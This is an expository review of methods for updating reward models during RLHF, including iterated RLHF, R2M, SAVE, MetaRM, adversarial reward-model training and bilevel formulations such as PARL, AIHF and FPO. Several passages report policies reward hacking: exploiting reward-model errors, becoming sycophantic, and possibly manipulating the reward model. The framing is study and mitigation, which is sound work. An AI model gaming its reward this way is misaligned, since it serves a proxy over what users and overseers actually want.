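In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of raters, so they could measure the true reward. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU for each seed, plus 18 hours to compute the gold scores.

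They varied what each round inherited from the earlier ones:

| Inherited from earlier rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest comparisons only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all comparisons pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward model | Newest only; mean or minimum score across rounds; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; the mean and minimum improved most at 160 million |
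| Starting policy | Supervised model; last round's policy; a point between the last round's starting and final weights | The supervised model was the most robust start |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, with restarts from the supervised model, it stayed positive under all three ways of combining data. Pooling's advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200.

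Pooling probably won mainly because it had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. A sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest 1,000 alone, which also suggests that forgetting old errors was a smaller problem here than in the invented-citation example. Newer comparisons help even without more data, since the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 led to a much better policy than the first-round reward model, which had the same number. A reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model would have tested the effect of quantity directly, but Wolf and colleagues did not include one.

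For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every configuration. Average scores also obscured part of the problem. The full distributions of reward-model and gold scores grew more alike as the policy's responses became more like those in the newest data, then diverged as the policy moved further. Retraining shifts the region where the reward model is accurate, but the policy leaves that region again if it is trained for long enough.

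Policies that had overoptimized rarely recovered. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When training restarted each round, with the same method of combining data, the policy improved every time. The KL penalty can't explain the difference, because its coefficient was only 0.0001. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy's loss of variety after prolonged training. In the two-response example, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), so a policy that gives a bad response 99.9% of the time learns about 250 times more slowly from a corrected reward model than one that gives it half the time. Starting each round from a point between the old and new weights raised the average score from round to round, but the most overoptimized seeds did not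 recover.

Restarting throws away the previous policy's training and limits each round to what one run can reach from the supervised model. The experiment used a single simulated rater and small models, so it provides little evidence about disagreement among human raters or how many rounds a large model needs.

There is also no theoretical guarantee that the rounds of retraining will converge. Wolf and colleagues cite work on predictors that influence the data they later predict. In that work, repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the predictor causes only a small change in the data. Policy optimization can violate this condition when two responses are nearly tied and the KL penalty is weak.

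### Updating the reward model at every training step

A policy can change a great deal in the week between two rounds of labeling. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy step without additional human labels.

An ordinary reward model condenses a prompt and response into one vector and passes it to a small scoring head, which outputs the score. R2M also gives the scoring head information from the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the policy's last layer computes for each token. A cross-attention module compares the reward model's vector with each token's hidden state and combines the hidden states into a second vector, giving more weight to those that match best. The scoring head receives a weighted mixture of the two vectors. All the weight starts on the original vector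 and gradually shifts toward the second during training.

After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scored response in the group sampled for a prompt as chosen and the lowest-scored one as rejected. It then trains the reward model on this pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that favours uneven scores within the group. The update changes only the cross-attention module and the scoring head. It adds little computation because the reward model's backbone, the large language model that produces the original vector, stays frozen.

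The table shows win rates in percent. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, and its figures here are adjusted for length. TL;DR is the task of summarizing Reddit posts. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the others in its group.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B |
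|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| RLOO, fixed reward model | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| RLOO, scoring head updated without hidden states | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| RLOO with R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 22.7 | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| GRPO with R2M | 25.8 | 35.6 | 81.0 |

The hidden states seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, Llama's win rate under RLOO fell to 25.4%, below the result with a fixed reward model. It fell to 24.4% when they added the cross-attention module but didn't train it. On the summarization task, updating the scoring head without hidden states did considerably worse than keeping the reward model fixed.

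Part of the gain may have little to do with preferences, though. Without the Bradley-Terry loss, R2M no longer trained on any pairs, yet Llama still reached 31.5%, keeping about half of the full improvement over RLOO. The remaining term can only reshape the scores within a group. It standardizes them first, so stretching all the gaps by the same factor leaves it unchanged, and it mostly favours scores that make one response stand out from the rest. As with reward variance, a clearer signal can speed up learning even if the reward model is no better at predicting what people want.

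### What an update without human labels can teach

In R2M, the reward model's own scores decide which response counts as better. If that response leads by d points, a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss widens the lead with a strength of 1 − σ(d). When a response with an invented citation wrongly leads by four points, the strength is 0.018, so the update makes the error slightly worse. Raters would prefer that response only 27% of the time, so training on their labels would shrink the lead with an average strength of σ(4) − 0.27 ≈ 0.71. For a near-tie with a lead of 0.1, the self-generated label has a strength of 0.48, so the update strongly favors whichever response is already ahead.

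Any new information must therefore come from somewhere other than the labels, such as the policy's pretraining. The policy might represent whether a cited paper exists when the reward model does not, and cross-attention would give the scoring head access to that feature. But the scoring head would still have to learn from the reward model's own rankings whether the feature should raise or lower the score. Training on the reward model's rankings of the new responses can also average away some of its mistakes without human judgments of those responses, provided it ranks most pairs correctly and its mistakes are scattered. The same training reinforces any consistent bias, such as overrating long answers or invented citations.

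R2M improved the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test set from 72.3% to 77.4% with Qwen as the policy and to 78.6% with Llama. Clearer score differences alone can't explain this gain, because they would not change the rankings. But language models supplied UltraFeedback's preference labels, and a language model judges AlpacaEval 2. The results on both benchmarks therefore show closer agreement with language-model judges, which may share biases with one another and with the reward model.

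Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, identify a weakness in pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses. If a group contains four equally good answers scored 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2, the rule still trains the reward model to separate the first from the last, which it may do by relying on a superficial difference in wording. Their alternative, SAVE, trains an extra output to predict the average score for each prompt, here 2.1. Responses well above this value become positive examples, those well below it become negative ones, and SAVE skips the rest. The threshold loosens during training until every response passes, so SAVE protects against near-ties only early in training.

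SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy across six benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.7% with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, and to 77.3% with the stronger Qwen3-4B. The highest-and-lowest rule, without R2M's hidden states, reached only 76.0% and 76.1% with the same two policies. Further training on old preference data gave 76.4%. Freezing the policy lowered SAVE's accuracy by 0.3 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B, so part of its small gain came from the policy's changing responses.

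Accuracy on PPE Preference, the only one of the six benchmarks that uses votes from human users, fell from 68.4% to 67.5% with one policy and rose to 68.6% with the other. These changes are little evidence that the reward model learned more about human preferences. The larger gains came on benchmarks that test correctness or resistance to stylistic distractions, where a model might well improve by making its existing knowledge more consistent.

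The same experiments also tested R2M, which helped much less than Huang and colleagues had reported. Compared with GRPO using a fixed reward model, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B, while SAVE raised it by 1.5 and 1.6. These experiments used a different reward model and reference model from the original R2M experiments, so they are not a direct replication. Restarting policy training with SAVE's finished reward model produced the best policies, raising the win rate by 3.9 and 2.6 points. As in iterated RLHF, the policy gained more from restarting with the improved reward model than from training alongside it.

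Self-rewarding models take this idea further by having the policy itself judge its responses.

### Reusing human critiques

Developers can get more use out of human judgments by recording them in a form that can be used to check new outputs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to training generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two responses and then choose one. Because there are only two options, such a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time.

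The researchers therefore gave extra reward to critiques that made the same main points as a human critique of the same pair. Only part of the data had human critiques, so they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict this reward and used its predictions for the rest. Here the generative reward model acts as the policy, and MetaRM as its reward model. In the online version, each training step first updates MetaRM on the latest critiques of pairs that have a human critique, then uses it to score the critiques of the other pairs.

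An offline MetaRM, trained once and then frozen, started about as accurate as the online one but got steadily worse as the critiques changed. The online version stayed accurate and led to better results on every benchmark in the comparison. On data similar to the training set, it nearly matched training with human critiques for every pair. The online version made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

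The human critiques give MetaRM a standard that R2M and SAVE lack. People write each critique once, and a language model can then compare any number of new critiques with it. The updates can therefore use the policy's current output without relying on MetaRM for the targets. Doing the same for ordinary chatbot responses would require something reusable for each prompt, such as a reference answer or a list of criteria.

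Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried training MetaRM on pairs without human critiques, using targets guessed from whether the final choice was right. This made no real difference: the average over seven benchmarks was 0.633 with the guessed targets and 0.634 without them. (The paper gives the second average as 0.648, but the seven scores in its table average 0.634.)

### Training on responses that fool the reward model

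Adversarial methods look for the reward model's mistakes on purpose. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), or APO, adapts an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real data. The policy trains to raise its score, and the reward model trains to score a set of "golden" answers above the policy's latest responses. The reward model also keeps fitting the original human comparisons, so its loss is

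L = L_BT(golden answer over policy response) + β₂ · L_BT(human comparisons),

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss and β₂ sets the weight of the human comparisons. The researchers used GPT-4's answers to about 20,000 prompts as the golden ones.

Over three rounds, the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose from 63.0% to 67.6%. A reward model trained on human comparisons for all 86,000 prompts in the dataset reached 72.3%, so GPT-4's answers closed about half the gap between having a quarter of the human data and having all of it. The policies' win rate over the starting model also rose, from 69% to 74% with direct preference optimization, but by less than a point with a simpler method that fine-tunes on the best-scored samples.

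However, APO made the reward model's probabilities less reliable. The calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual preference rates, rose from 0.019 to 0.031. When the researchers kept updating one reward model instead of training a new one each round, the error reached 0.093 and policy training failed in the third round. Without the human comparisons in the loss, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

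APO's labels are also a problem, because they mark every policy response as worse than the golden answer. That assumption is fair when the policy is a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 wrote the golden answers, but it becomes less fair as the policy improves. The reward model can also lower this part of its loss by recognizing GPT-4's style.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) search more directly for a reward model's mistakes. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. It keeps the most extreme cases and pairs each one with an above-average response from the supervised model, marking the adversarial response as rejected. It then trains a new reward model from scratch on the original preference data plus about 1,000 of these pairs.

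In a test with a gold reward model, the attack worked on all 128 prompts, producing responses that the target reward model scored above average but whose gold scores fell in the bottom 5%. Ordinary policy training, run for three times as long as was useful, produced such responses for only about 1% of prompts. Against three large public reward models, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some of the responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked, and ordinary policies could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

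No human checks these labels during training. They rest on the assumption that a response is bad if two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. Bukharin and colleagues tested this and found a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and gold score among the adversarial responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so it makes sense for Adv-RM to use only extreme cases. It will still miss any error that both reward models share. If both overrate length, for example, a long and empty answer gets a high score from each and never enters the training data. The search also takes a lot of compute, because every round requires a full reinforcement learning run for the attacking policy.

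In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model frozen and train a separate detector on its internal representations. Another policy searches for exploits, and the detector learns to recognize them. Training that policy to game coding tasks also made it more sycophantic, and a detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Such transfer would make adversarial data more valuable, because developers cannot realistically find every exploit separately.

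Correcting known exploits may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for clinical counseling against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward-model score kept rising, but the score on an external counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". The researchers then had a language model read a sample of responses every five steps and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. With these penalties, the final benchmark score was 3.80. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not prevent reward hacking, and adding the penalties still improved the results.

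This result is less hopeful than Adv-RM's. Bukharin and colleagues stopped retraining once their own attack failed, but a policy under continued training can find other kinds of exploits. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Evolving penalties have a similar weakness. If the language model that writes them does not identify a habit that patients dislike as a problem, it will not write a penalty for it.

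## Joint training as a nested optimization problem

Iterated RLHF and methods such as R2M keep the reward model up to date, but they update each model as if the other were fixed. The policy's gradient favors responses that the current reward model scores highly, without accounting for how those responses will change the reward model at the next retraining. The reward model's gradient improves the fit to comparisons already collected, but doesn't reflect how a new reward will change the responses that need scoring.

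Alternating between such reward model and policy updates can produce a poor policy even when every label is correct. Suppose a response of y hundred words has a true reward of 4y − y², which peaks at 4 for 200 words. The reward model can only score responses in proportion to their length, as w·y, and the policy writes responses that are all the same length. Refitting the reward model to the true reward at that length gives w = 4 − y. The policy maximizes w·y − 0.125y², where the second term stands in for the KL penalty. With w fixed, the slope of this objective is w − 0.25y. If the policy takes small steps and developers refit w after each one, the slope becomes 4 − 1.25y, and training stops at y = 3.2, or 320 words.

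At 320 words the true reward is only 2.56. The reward model scores these responses exactly right, so more labels on them would not change it, but it still gives longer responses higher scores. If we substitute the refitted w into the objective before taking the slope, the objective becomes (4 − y)y − 0.125y², which peaks at 178 words, where the true reward is 3.95.

### Leaders and followers

Finding the 178-word answer means solving a bilevel problem, an optimization problem whose objective depends on the solution of a second problem inside it:

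maximize F(a, b*(a)) over a, where b*(a) is the b that maximizes G(a, b).

In the example, a is the length, b is the reward model's weight w, F is the policy's objective, and G is highest when the reward model's error is lowest. The same structure describes a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice knowing that a follower will make its best response. In RLHF, "leader" and "follower" indicate only which model's training objective accounts for the other's retraining, not that either model deliberates.

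*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with simultaneous play, where the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. The 320-word result is a Nash equilibrium, but the 178-word result is not, because the policy could raise its score by writing more if the reward model stayed fixed. Writing 178 words is the better choice only because the reward model would change in response. The leader-follower definition also needs a rule for ties among the follower's best responses, since the leader may do well against one and badly against another.

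To solve the nested problem by gradient steps, developers need the total slope of F:

dF/da = ∂F/∂a + ∂F/∂b · db*/da.

Alternating updates use only ∂F/∂a. The other term requires the rate at which the follower's best response changes. At the best response, ∂G/∂b is zero, and it stays zero as a changes. Differentiating that condition gives

db*/da = −(∂²G/∂b∂a) / (∂²G/∂b²).

In the length example, db*/da is −1 and ∂F/∂b is y, so the extra term is −y. At 320 words the ordinary slope is zero and the extra term is −3.2, which pushes the policy toward shorter responses.

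For a neural network, the denominator is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, and the division means inverting it. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute in full. Much of the work on joint training consists of ways around this step.

### PARL: the reward designer leads

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes the reward designer the leader. The designer chooses reward parameters ν, and the policy responds with the parameters θ*(ν) that maximize the resulting reward. The designer's objective, G(ν, θ*(ν)), can be any measure of how well that policy behaves. For RLHF, *PARL* uses the average of log P_ν(choice) over pairs of responses generated by the optimal policy, where P_ν(choice) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the rater's actual choice. Ordinary reward-model training maximizes the same quantity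 on a fixed dataset, whereas in *PARL* changing ν changes the policy and therefore the dataset.

The gradient therefore has two terms:

∇G = E[∇ log P_ν(choice)] + E[log P_ν(choice) · ∇ log π*(pair)],

where all gradients are with respect to ν and π*(pair) is the probability that the optimal policy writes those two responses. The first term is the usual reward-model update. The second shifts the reward toward values whose optimal policy writes pairs that the reward model predicts well. Computing it requires the inverse Hessian of the policy's objective, because π* depends on ν only through θ*(ν).

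Chakraborty and colleagues consider the usual objective incorrect because it omits this second term. But adding it does not necessarily improve the policy. Suppose raters prefer a good answer to a bad one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and β is 0.5. If the reward model has the right gap, the optimal policy gives the good answer 98% of the time. Nearly every pair then consists of two identical answers, between which raters choose at random, and the average log-likelihood is −0.68. If the reward model understates the gap as 0.5, the policy gives the good answer only 73% of the time. More pairs then contain one good and one bad answer, and the average log-likelihood rises to −0.63. The nested objective is therefore higher for the less accurate reward model, even though the resulting policy is worse.

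The likelihood measures how predictable the raters' choices are, and a choice between two excellent answers can be harder to predict than a choice between an excellent answer and a poor one. PARL's general form allows a different upper objective, such as a direct evaluation of the policy, and also allows a regularizer on the reward parameters. The choice of upper objective matters a great deal because the leader's updates follow the gradient of whatever objective the designer specifies.

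The algorithm, A-PARL, takes a fixed number of policy-gradient steps to approximate the optimal policy, then updates the reward once. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on simulated robots in DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, with tasks such as walking, pressing a button and opening a door. Simulated teachers compared the robots' movements using the true reward, with some deliberate mistakes to mimic people. Averaged over five seeds, A-PARL performed nearly as well as training on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. After 500,000 steps of the door task, its robot arm opened the door, while an arm trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method that alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, got stuck. None of these tasks involves a language model, and the policies are small enough that second derivatives are far less of an obstacle.

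### Learning from demonstrations and preferences together

A nested problem can also arise from combining two kinds of data. In standard RLHF, the written demonstrations train only the starting policy, and the comparisons train only the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use both to fit the reward. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), solves

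maximize w₁ · L₁(π_R) + L₂(R) over R, where π_R is the optimal policy for reward R with the usual KL penalty.

L₂ is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of the comparisons. L₁ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the optimal policy, and w₁ is its weight. If w₁ is zero, the problem is no longer nested, because the comparisons come from a fixed dataset and L₂ does not depend on the policy. Developers can then fit the reward first and the policy afterwards, as in ordinary RLHF. PARL uses no demonstrations, but its problem is still nested because its comparisons come from the changing policy.

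AIHF avoids the inverse Hessian because the optimal policy has a known formula. Under π_R, the log-probability of a demonstration y is

log π_R(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + R(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The reference term does not depend on the reward. The gradient of log Z(x) is the average gradient of R/β over the optimal policy's own responses. So

∇L₁ = (1/β) · (average ∇R on demonstrations − average ∇R on the policy's responses).

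Each update raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers those of the current policy's responses. *SAIL* (2024) uses the same formula to rewrite the two-level problem as a single-level problem.

In the earlier example with responses A and B, the optimal policy gives B 65% of the time when β is 0.5. If people wrote B in 90% of their demonstrations, the gradient on B's score is (0.90 − 0.65)/0.5 = 0.5. Training on demonstrations alone would raise the gap between the two scores from 1 to 1.79, at which point the policy also gives B 90% of the time. The comparisons pull the gap back toward the one implied by the raters' choices. Adversarial Preference Optimization also raises the scores of good answers above those of the policy's responses, but here the demonstrations stop changing the scores once the policy matches them.

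This treats an answer's frequency among the demonstrations as evidence of its value. If people often write an answer because it is easy to write, the reward model will learn to score it highly.

Li and colleagues give a statistical reason for combining demonstrations and comparisons. Suppose two responses are equally good. Each appears in 50 of 100 demonstrations, but people preferred the first in 6 of 10 comparisons. In their calculation, RLHF applies the full 6-to-4 preference to the even split in the demonstrations, so the policy gives the first response 60% of the time. AIHF pools all 110 observations and gives it 56/110, or 51%. The results are the same with the amounts reversed, when 10 demonstrations split 6 to 4 and 100 comparisons split evenly. A stronger KL penalty is a simpler remedy for noisy comparisons. Doubling β without refitting the reward would lower RLHF's 60% to 55% in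 the first case, but it would not help in the reversed case, where the noise is in the reference policy.

### How well joint learning works on language models

Li and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and used 10,000 of the preferred responses as demonstrations. They scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model and averaged the scores over three runs.

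| Method | Score with 5,000 comparisons | Score with 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF's lead over RLHF shrank from 0.46 to 0.29 when the number of comparisons doubled, which fits the argument that demonstrations matter most when comparisons are scarce. AIHF also stayed closer to the starting policy. Direct AIHF adds a loss on demonstrations to direct preference optimization and drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for an explicit reward model. It did much worse than AIHF here, so the nested structure seems to have helped.

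The results were closer with Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues used about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The starting model averaged 59.5%, direct preference optimization 63.2%, Direct AIHF 64.3% and AIHF 64.7%. Direct AIHF, which avoids the nested problem, therefore achieved about 70% of AIHF's gain over direct preference optimization. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 58.4%.

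Direct AIHF's result is also hard to credit to the demonstrations, because its average rose from 63.5% to 64.3% as the researchers cut the weight on demonstrations from 0.01 to 0.0001. Their hardware could not run AIHF with PPO at this size, so they updated the policy with an online form of direct preference optimization, in which the reward model chose the best and worst of several responses.

On RewardBench, the jointly trained reward model had 76.8% accuracy on reasoning, compared with 69.2% for a reward model trained only on comparisons. Their accuracy differed by about a point or less on ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety.

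### The policy as leader

In iterated RLHF, the reward model retrains on whatever the policy writes, which makes the policy the more natural leader. *STA-RLHF* (2024) adopted this order but did not work out the full gradient. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, did so for the problem

maximize J(θ, φ*(θ)) over θ, where φ*(θ) minimizes L(θ, φ).

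Here θ are the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J is the expected score minus the KL penalty, and L is the reward model's average loss on the policy's responses, plus any regularization. For simplicity, the derivation first assumes that each response receives a numerical label.

1. The total gradient is the usual policy gradient plus the gradient of J with respect to φ, multiplied by dφ*/dθ. Since φ affects J only through the scores, its gradient is ḡ, the average of ∇_φ r over the policy's responses.
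2. The best-response condition gives dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∇²_φθ L, where H is the Hessian of the reward model's loss.
3. The policy affects L only by changing how often each response occurs. So ∇²_φθ L is the average of ∇_φ ℓ · (∇_θ log π)ᵀ, where ℓ is the loss on a single response.
4. Define I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ · ∇_φ ℓ. This is the influence function, a standard tool in statistics. It measures how the fully retrained parameters would shift if one response had slightly more weight in the training data.

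Putting these together, the extra term has the same form as a policy gradient, with ḡ · I(x, y) in place of the reward. Gauthier and colleagues call it the parameter-steering term. The whole gradient is the one that ordinary training would follow if each response's reward were

r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

The added amount measures how much training on a response would raise or lower the average score of everything the policy writes.

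Whether this gives the policy an incentive to manipulate the reward model depends on the labels. Suppose the reward model minimizes squared error without regularization and has a free constant term. At its optimum, its errors on the policy's responses average to zero, so the average score equals the average label. If the labels are the true reward, then J is the true reward minus the KL penalty, and a policy that anticipates retraining gains nothing by manipulating the reward model. If raters consistently overrate something, the same policy will pursue it. With pairwise comparisons, retraining matches predicted choice probabilities to actual ones rather than scores to rewards, so the equality no longer holds in general.

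### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term alignment collapse for what can happen when training omits the steering term. The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, the reward model retrains on them, and the pair never reaches the solution of the nested problem. (*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, also from 2026, uses the phrase for a different problem, the loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning.)

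When the labels are correct, a training step on an overrated response lowers its score, which contradicts the paper's description of retraining as reinforcing the errors that the policy exploits. The explanation in the paper's appendix is more plausible. By the time the reward model has corrected one overestimate, the policy has moved to another region where the scores are wrong. In the length example, each round of retraining corrects the score without changing the direction in which the policy is moving.

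The proof of a bad outcome covers a similar case, in which the reward model is linear with no constant term and the policy jumps to its exact best response after each update. The policy then never leaves the line set by the reward model's initial weights. Under conditions that include a small learning rate, it goes past the best point on that line and settles beyond it. Even the best point is worse than the true optimum unless the line happens to pass through that optimum. In a simulation with 50 dimensions, only three of which affected the true reward, a policy trained without the steering term kept drifting further into the other 47.

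### Foresighted policy optimization

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term back with an adjustable weight γ. To make it affordable, Gauthier and colleagues replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, use the gradient of the response's own score in place of the average ḡ, and evaluate everything at the current reward model instead of a fully retrained one. What remains is

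−∇_φ r · ∇_φ ℓ.

This first-order approximation is TracIn's measure of how much one gradient step on a response would change that response's own score. TracIn is an existing method for tracing the influence of training data. With squared error, the approximation equals −(r − U) · ‖∇_φ r‖², where U is the true reward, so the correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones.

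But this version requires knowing the true reward, U. With c = γ‖∇_φ r‖², the corrected reward is r − c(r − U) = (1 − c)r + cU, a blend of the reward model's score and the true reward. In the invented-citation example, the score is 4 and the true reward is −1, so with c at 0.5 the corrected reward is 1.5. A policy trained on this blend would improve even if the reward model never changed. Results with this version therefore mix the benefit of anticipating retraining with the benefit of access to U.

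A second version, called lookahead, does not need the true reward. It compares scores from two successive versions of the reward model and treats a response as overrated if its score has just fallen. It then extrapolates by adding a multiple of the latest change to the score. For pairwise comparisons, it does the same with the change in the gap between the two responses' scores. The inference is strictly valid only if the reward model has just trained on that response, and in practice the policy's candidates are new. Still, the estimated error had the right sign for 93% of candidates in the language-model test.

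### The test on Llama

Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations, with one UltraFeedback prompt per iteration. The policy generated eight short candidates and trained to imitate one of them. Standard RLHF selected the candidate with the highest reward-model score, while the FPO versions added their correction to that score before selecting. The reward model then trained on a comparison between the selected response and one from a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which also served as the preference oracle that labeled the comparison.

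After training, Qwen3.5-9B compared the models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which test for common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with oracle against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

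The 63.2% combines the effect of foresight with the effect of extra oracle judgments. That version consulted the oracle about all eight candidates before choosing one, while standard RLHF used the oracle only to label the chosen response. The experiment had no baseline that used the same number of oracle judgments to train the reward model, so it does not separate the two effects.

The oracle is also an odd substitute for human preferences. It rates a response by how probable its words are under the frozen Llama model that the policy started from. Favouring probable responses keeps the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. The paper never compares the trained models with the model before training, so the result may show only that FPO degraded the policy less.

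Some wins may also come from caution, because the judge's instructions penalized confident false statements. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the standard model correctly answered that none do, while FPO with the oracle refused to give any information. It also would not name the United Arab Emirates from a simple description. General knowledge does not appear to have declined, since all three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

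Lookahead's 54.6% win rate is the fairer test of the idea, but it is weak evidence. It falls to 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The one-sided p-value of 0.029 reflects variation among questions but not between training runs. Each method was trained only once, in an experiment that took about ten hours on a laptop, and differences between runs could easily be as large as the one observed.

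### When the steering term matters

If the reward model can represent the true reward and has enough data to learn it, new responses do not change its best parameters, so the steering term is zero. In the length example, a reward model that could also learn a y² term would recover 4y − y² from varied data, and ordinary training would stop at 178 words.

Gauthier and colleagues found the same dependence on capacity in a simulation with a ten-dimensional action. Standard training ended far from the optimum when the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units. Either widening the layers to 256 units or training on all past data largely removed the problem, but enlarging the store of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Pooling all comparisons was also the best choice in Wolf and colleagues' iterated experiments. Widening the reward model and training on all past data are both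 simpler than FPO, and developers can do either without knowing the true reward.

Gauthier and colleagues trained only the final layer of the reward model in the Llama test, which left it very little capacity to adapt. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a large reward model would behave if every layer were trained, and they did not repeat the capacity experiment with language models.

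Freezing the other layers does make the theory fit better. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. For a final linear layer, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, and a penalty on large weights makes it strongly convex. The assumption fails for a full neural network. In the ten-dimensional simulation, the researchers computed the Hessian at 81 points during training and found at least one direction of downward curvature at every point. The exact and approximate corrections still pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, which supports replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. But without a unique best response, the formula for dφ*/dθ has no clear meaning, so this similarity does not show that either correction predicts how the reward model would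 change.

### What each order assumes and what the proofs establish

| | PARL | AIHF | FPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reward model | Reward model | Policy |
| Leader's objective | Any evaluation of the policy; for RLHF, fit to comparisons of its responses | Fit to fixed demonstrations and comparisons | Reward-model score minus KL penalty |
| Follower | Policy, fully trained for each reward | Policy, fully trained for each reward | Reward model, fully retrained for each policy |
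| New labels during training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Convergence result | Error falls as 1/T | Error falls as 1/√K | None for the correction |

In principle, each reward update requires a complete run of reinforcement learning when the reward model leads, and each policy update requires new labels and a fully retrained reward model when the policy leads. Practical methods do neither. A-PARL and AIHF update the reward after partial policy training, and the Llama test updated the reward model by one small step for every four prompts. Iterated RLHF contains both orders, because the policy adapts to a fixed reward model within each round and the reward model adapts to the policy between rounds.

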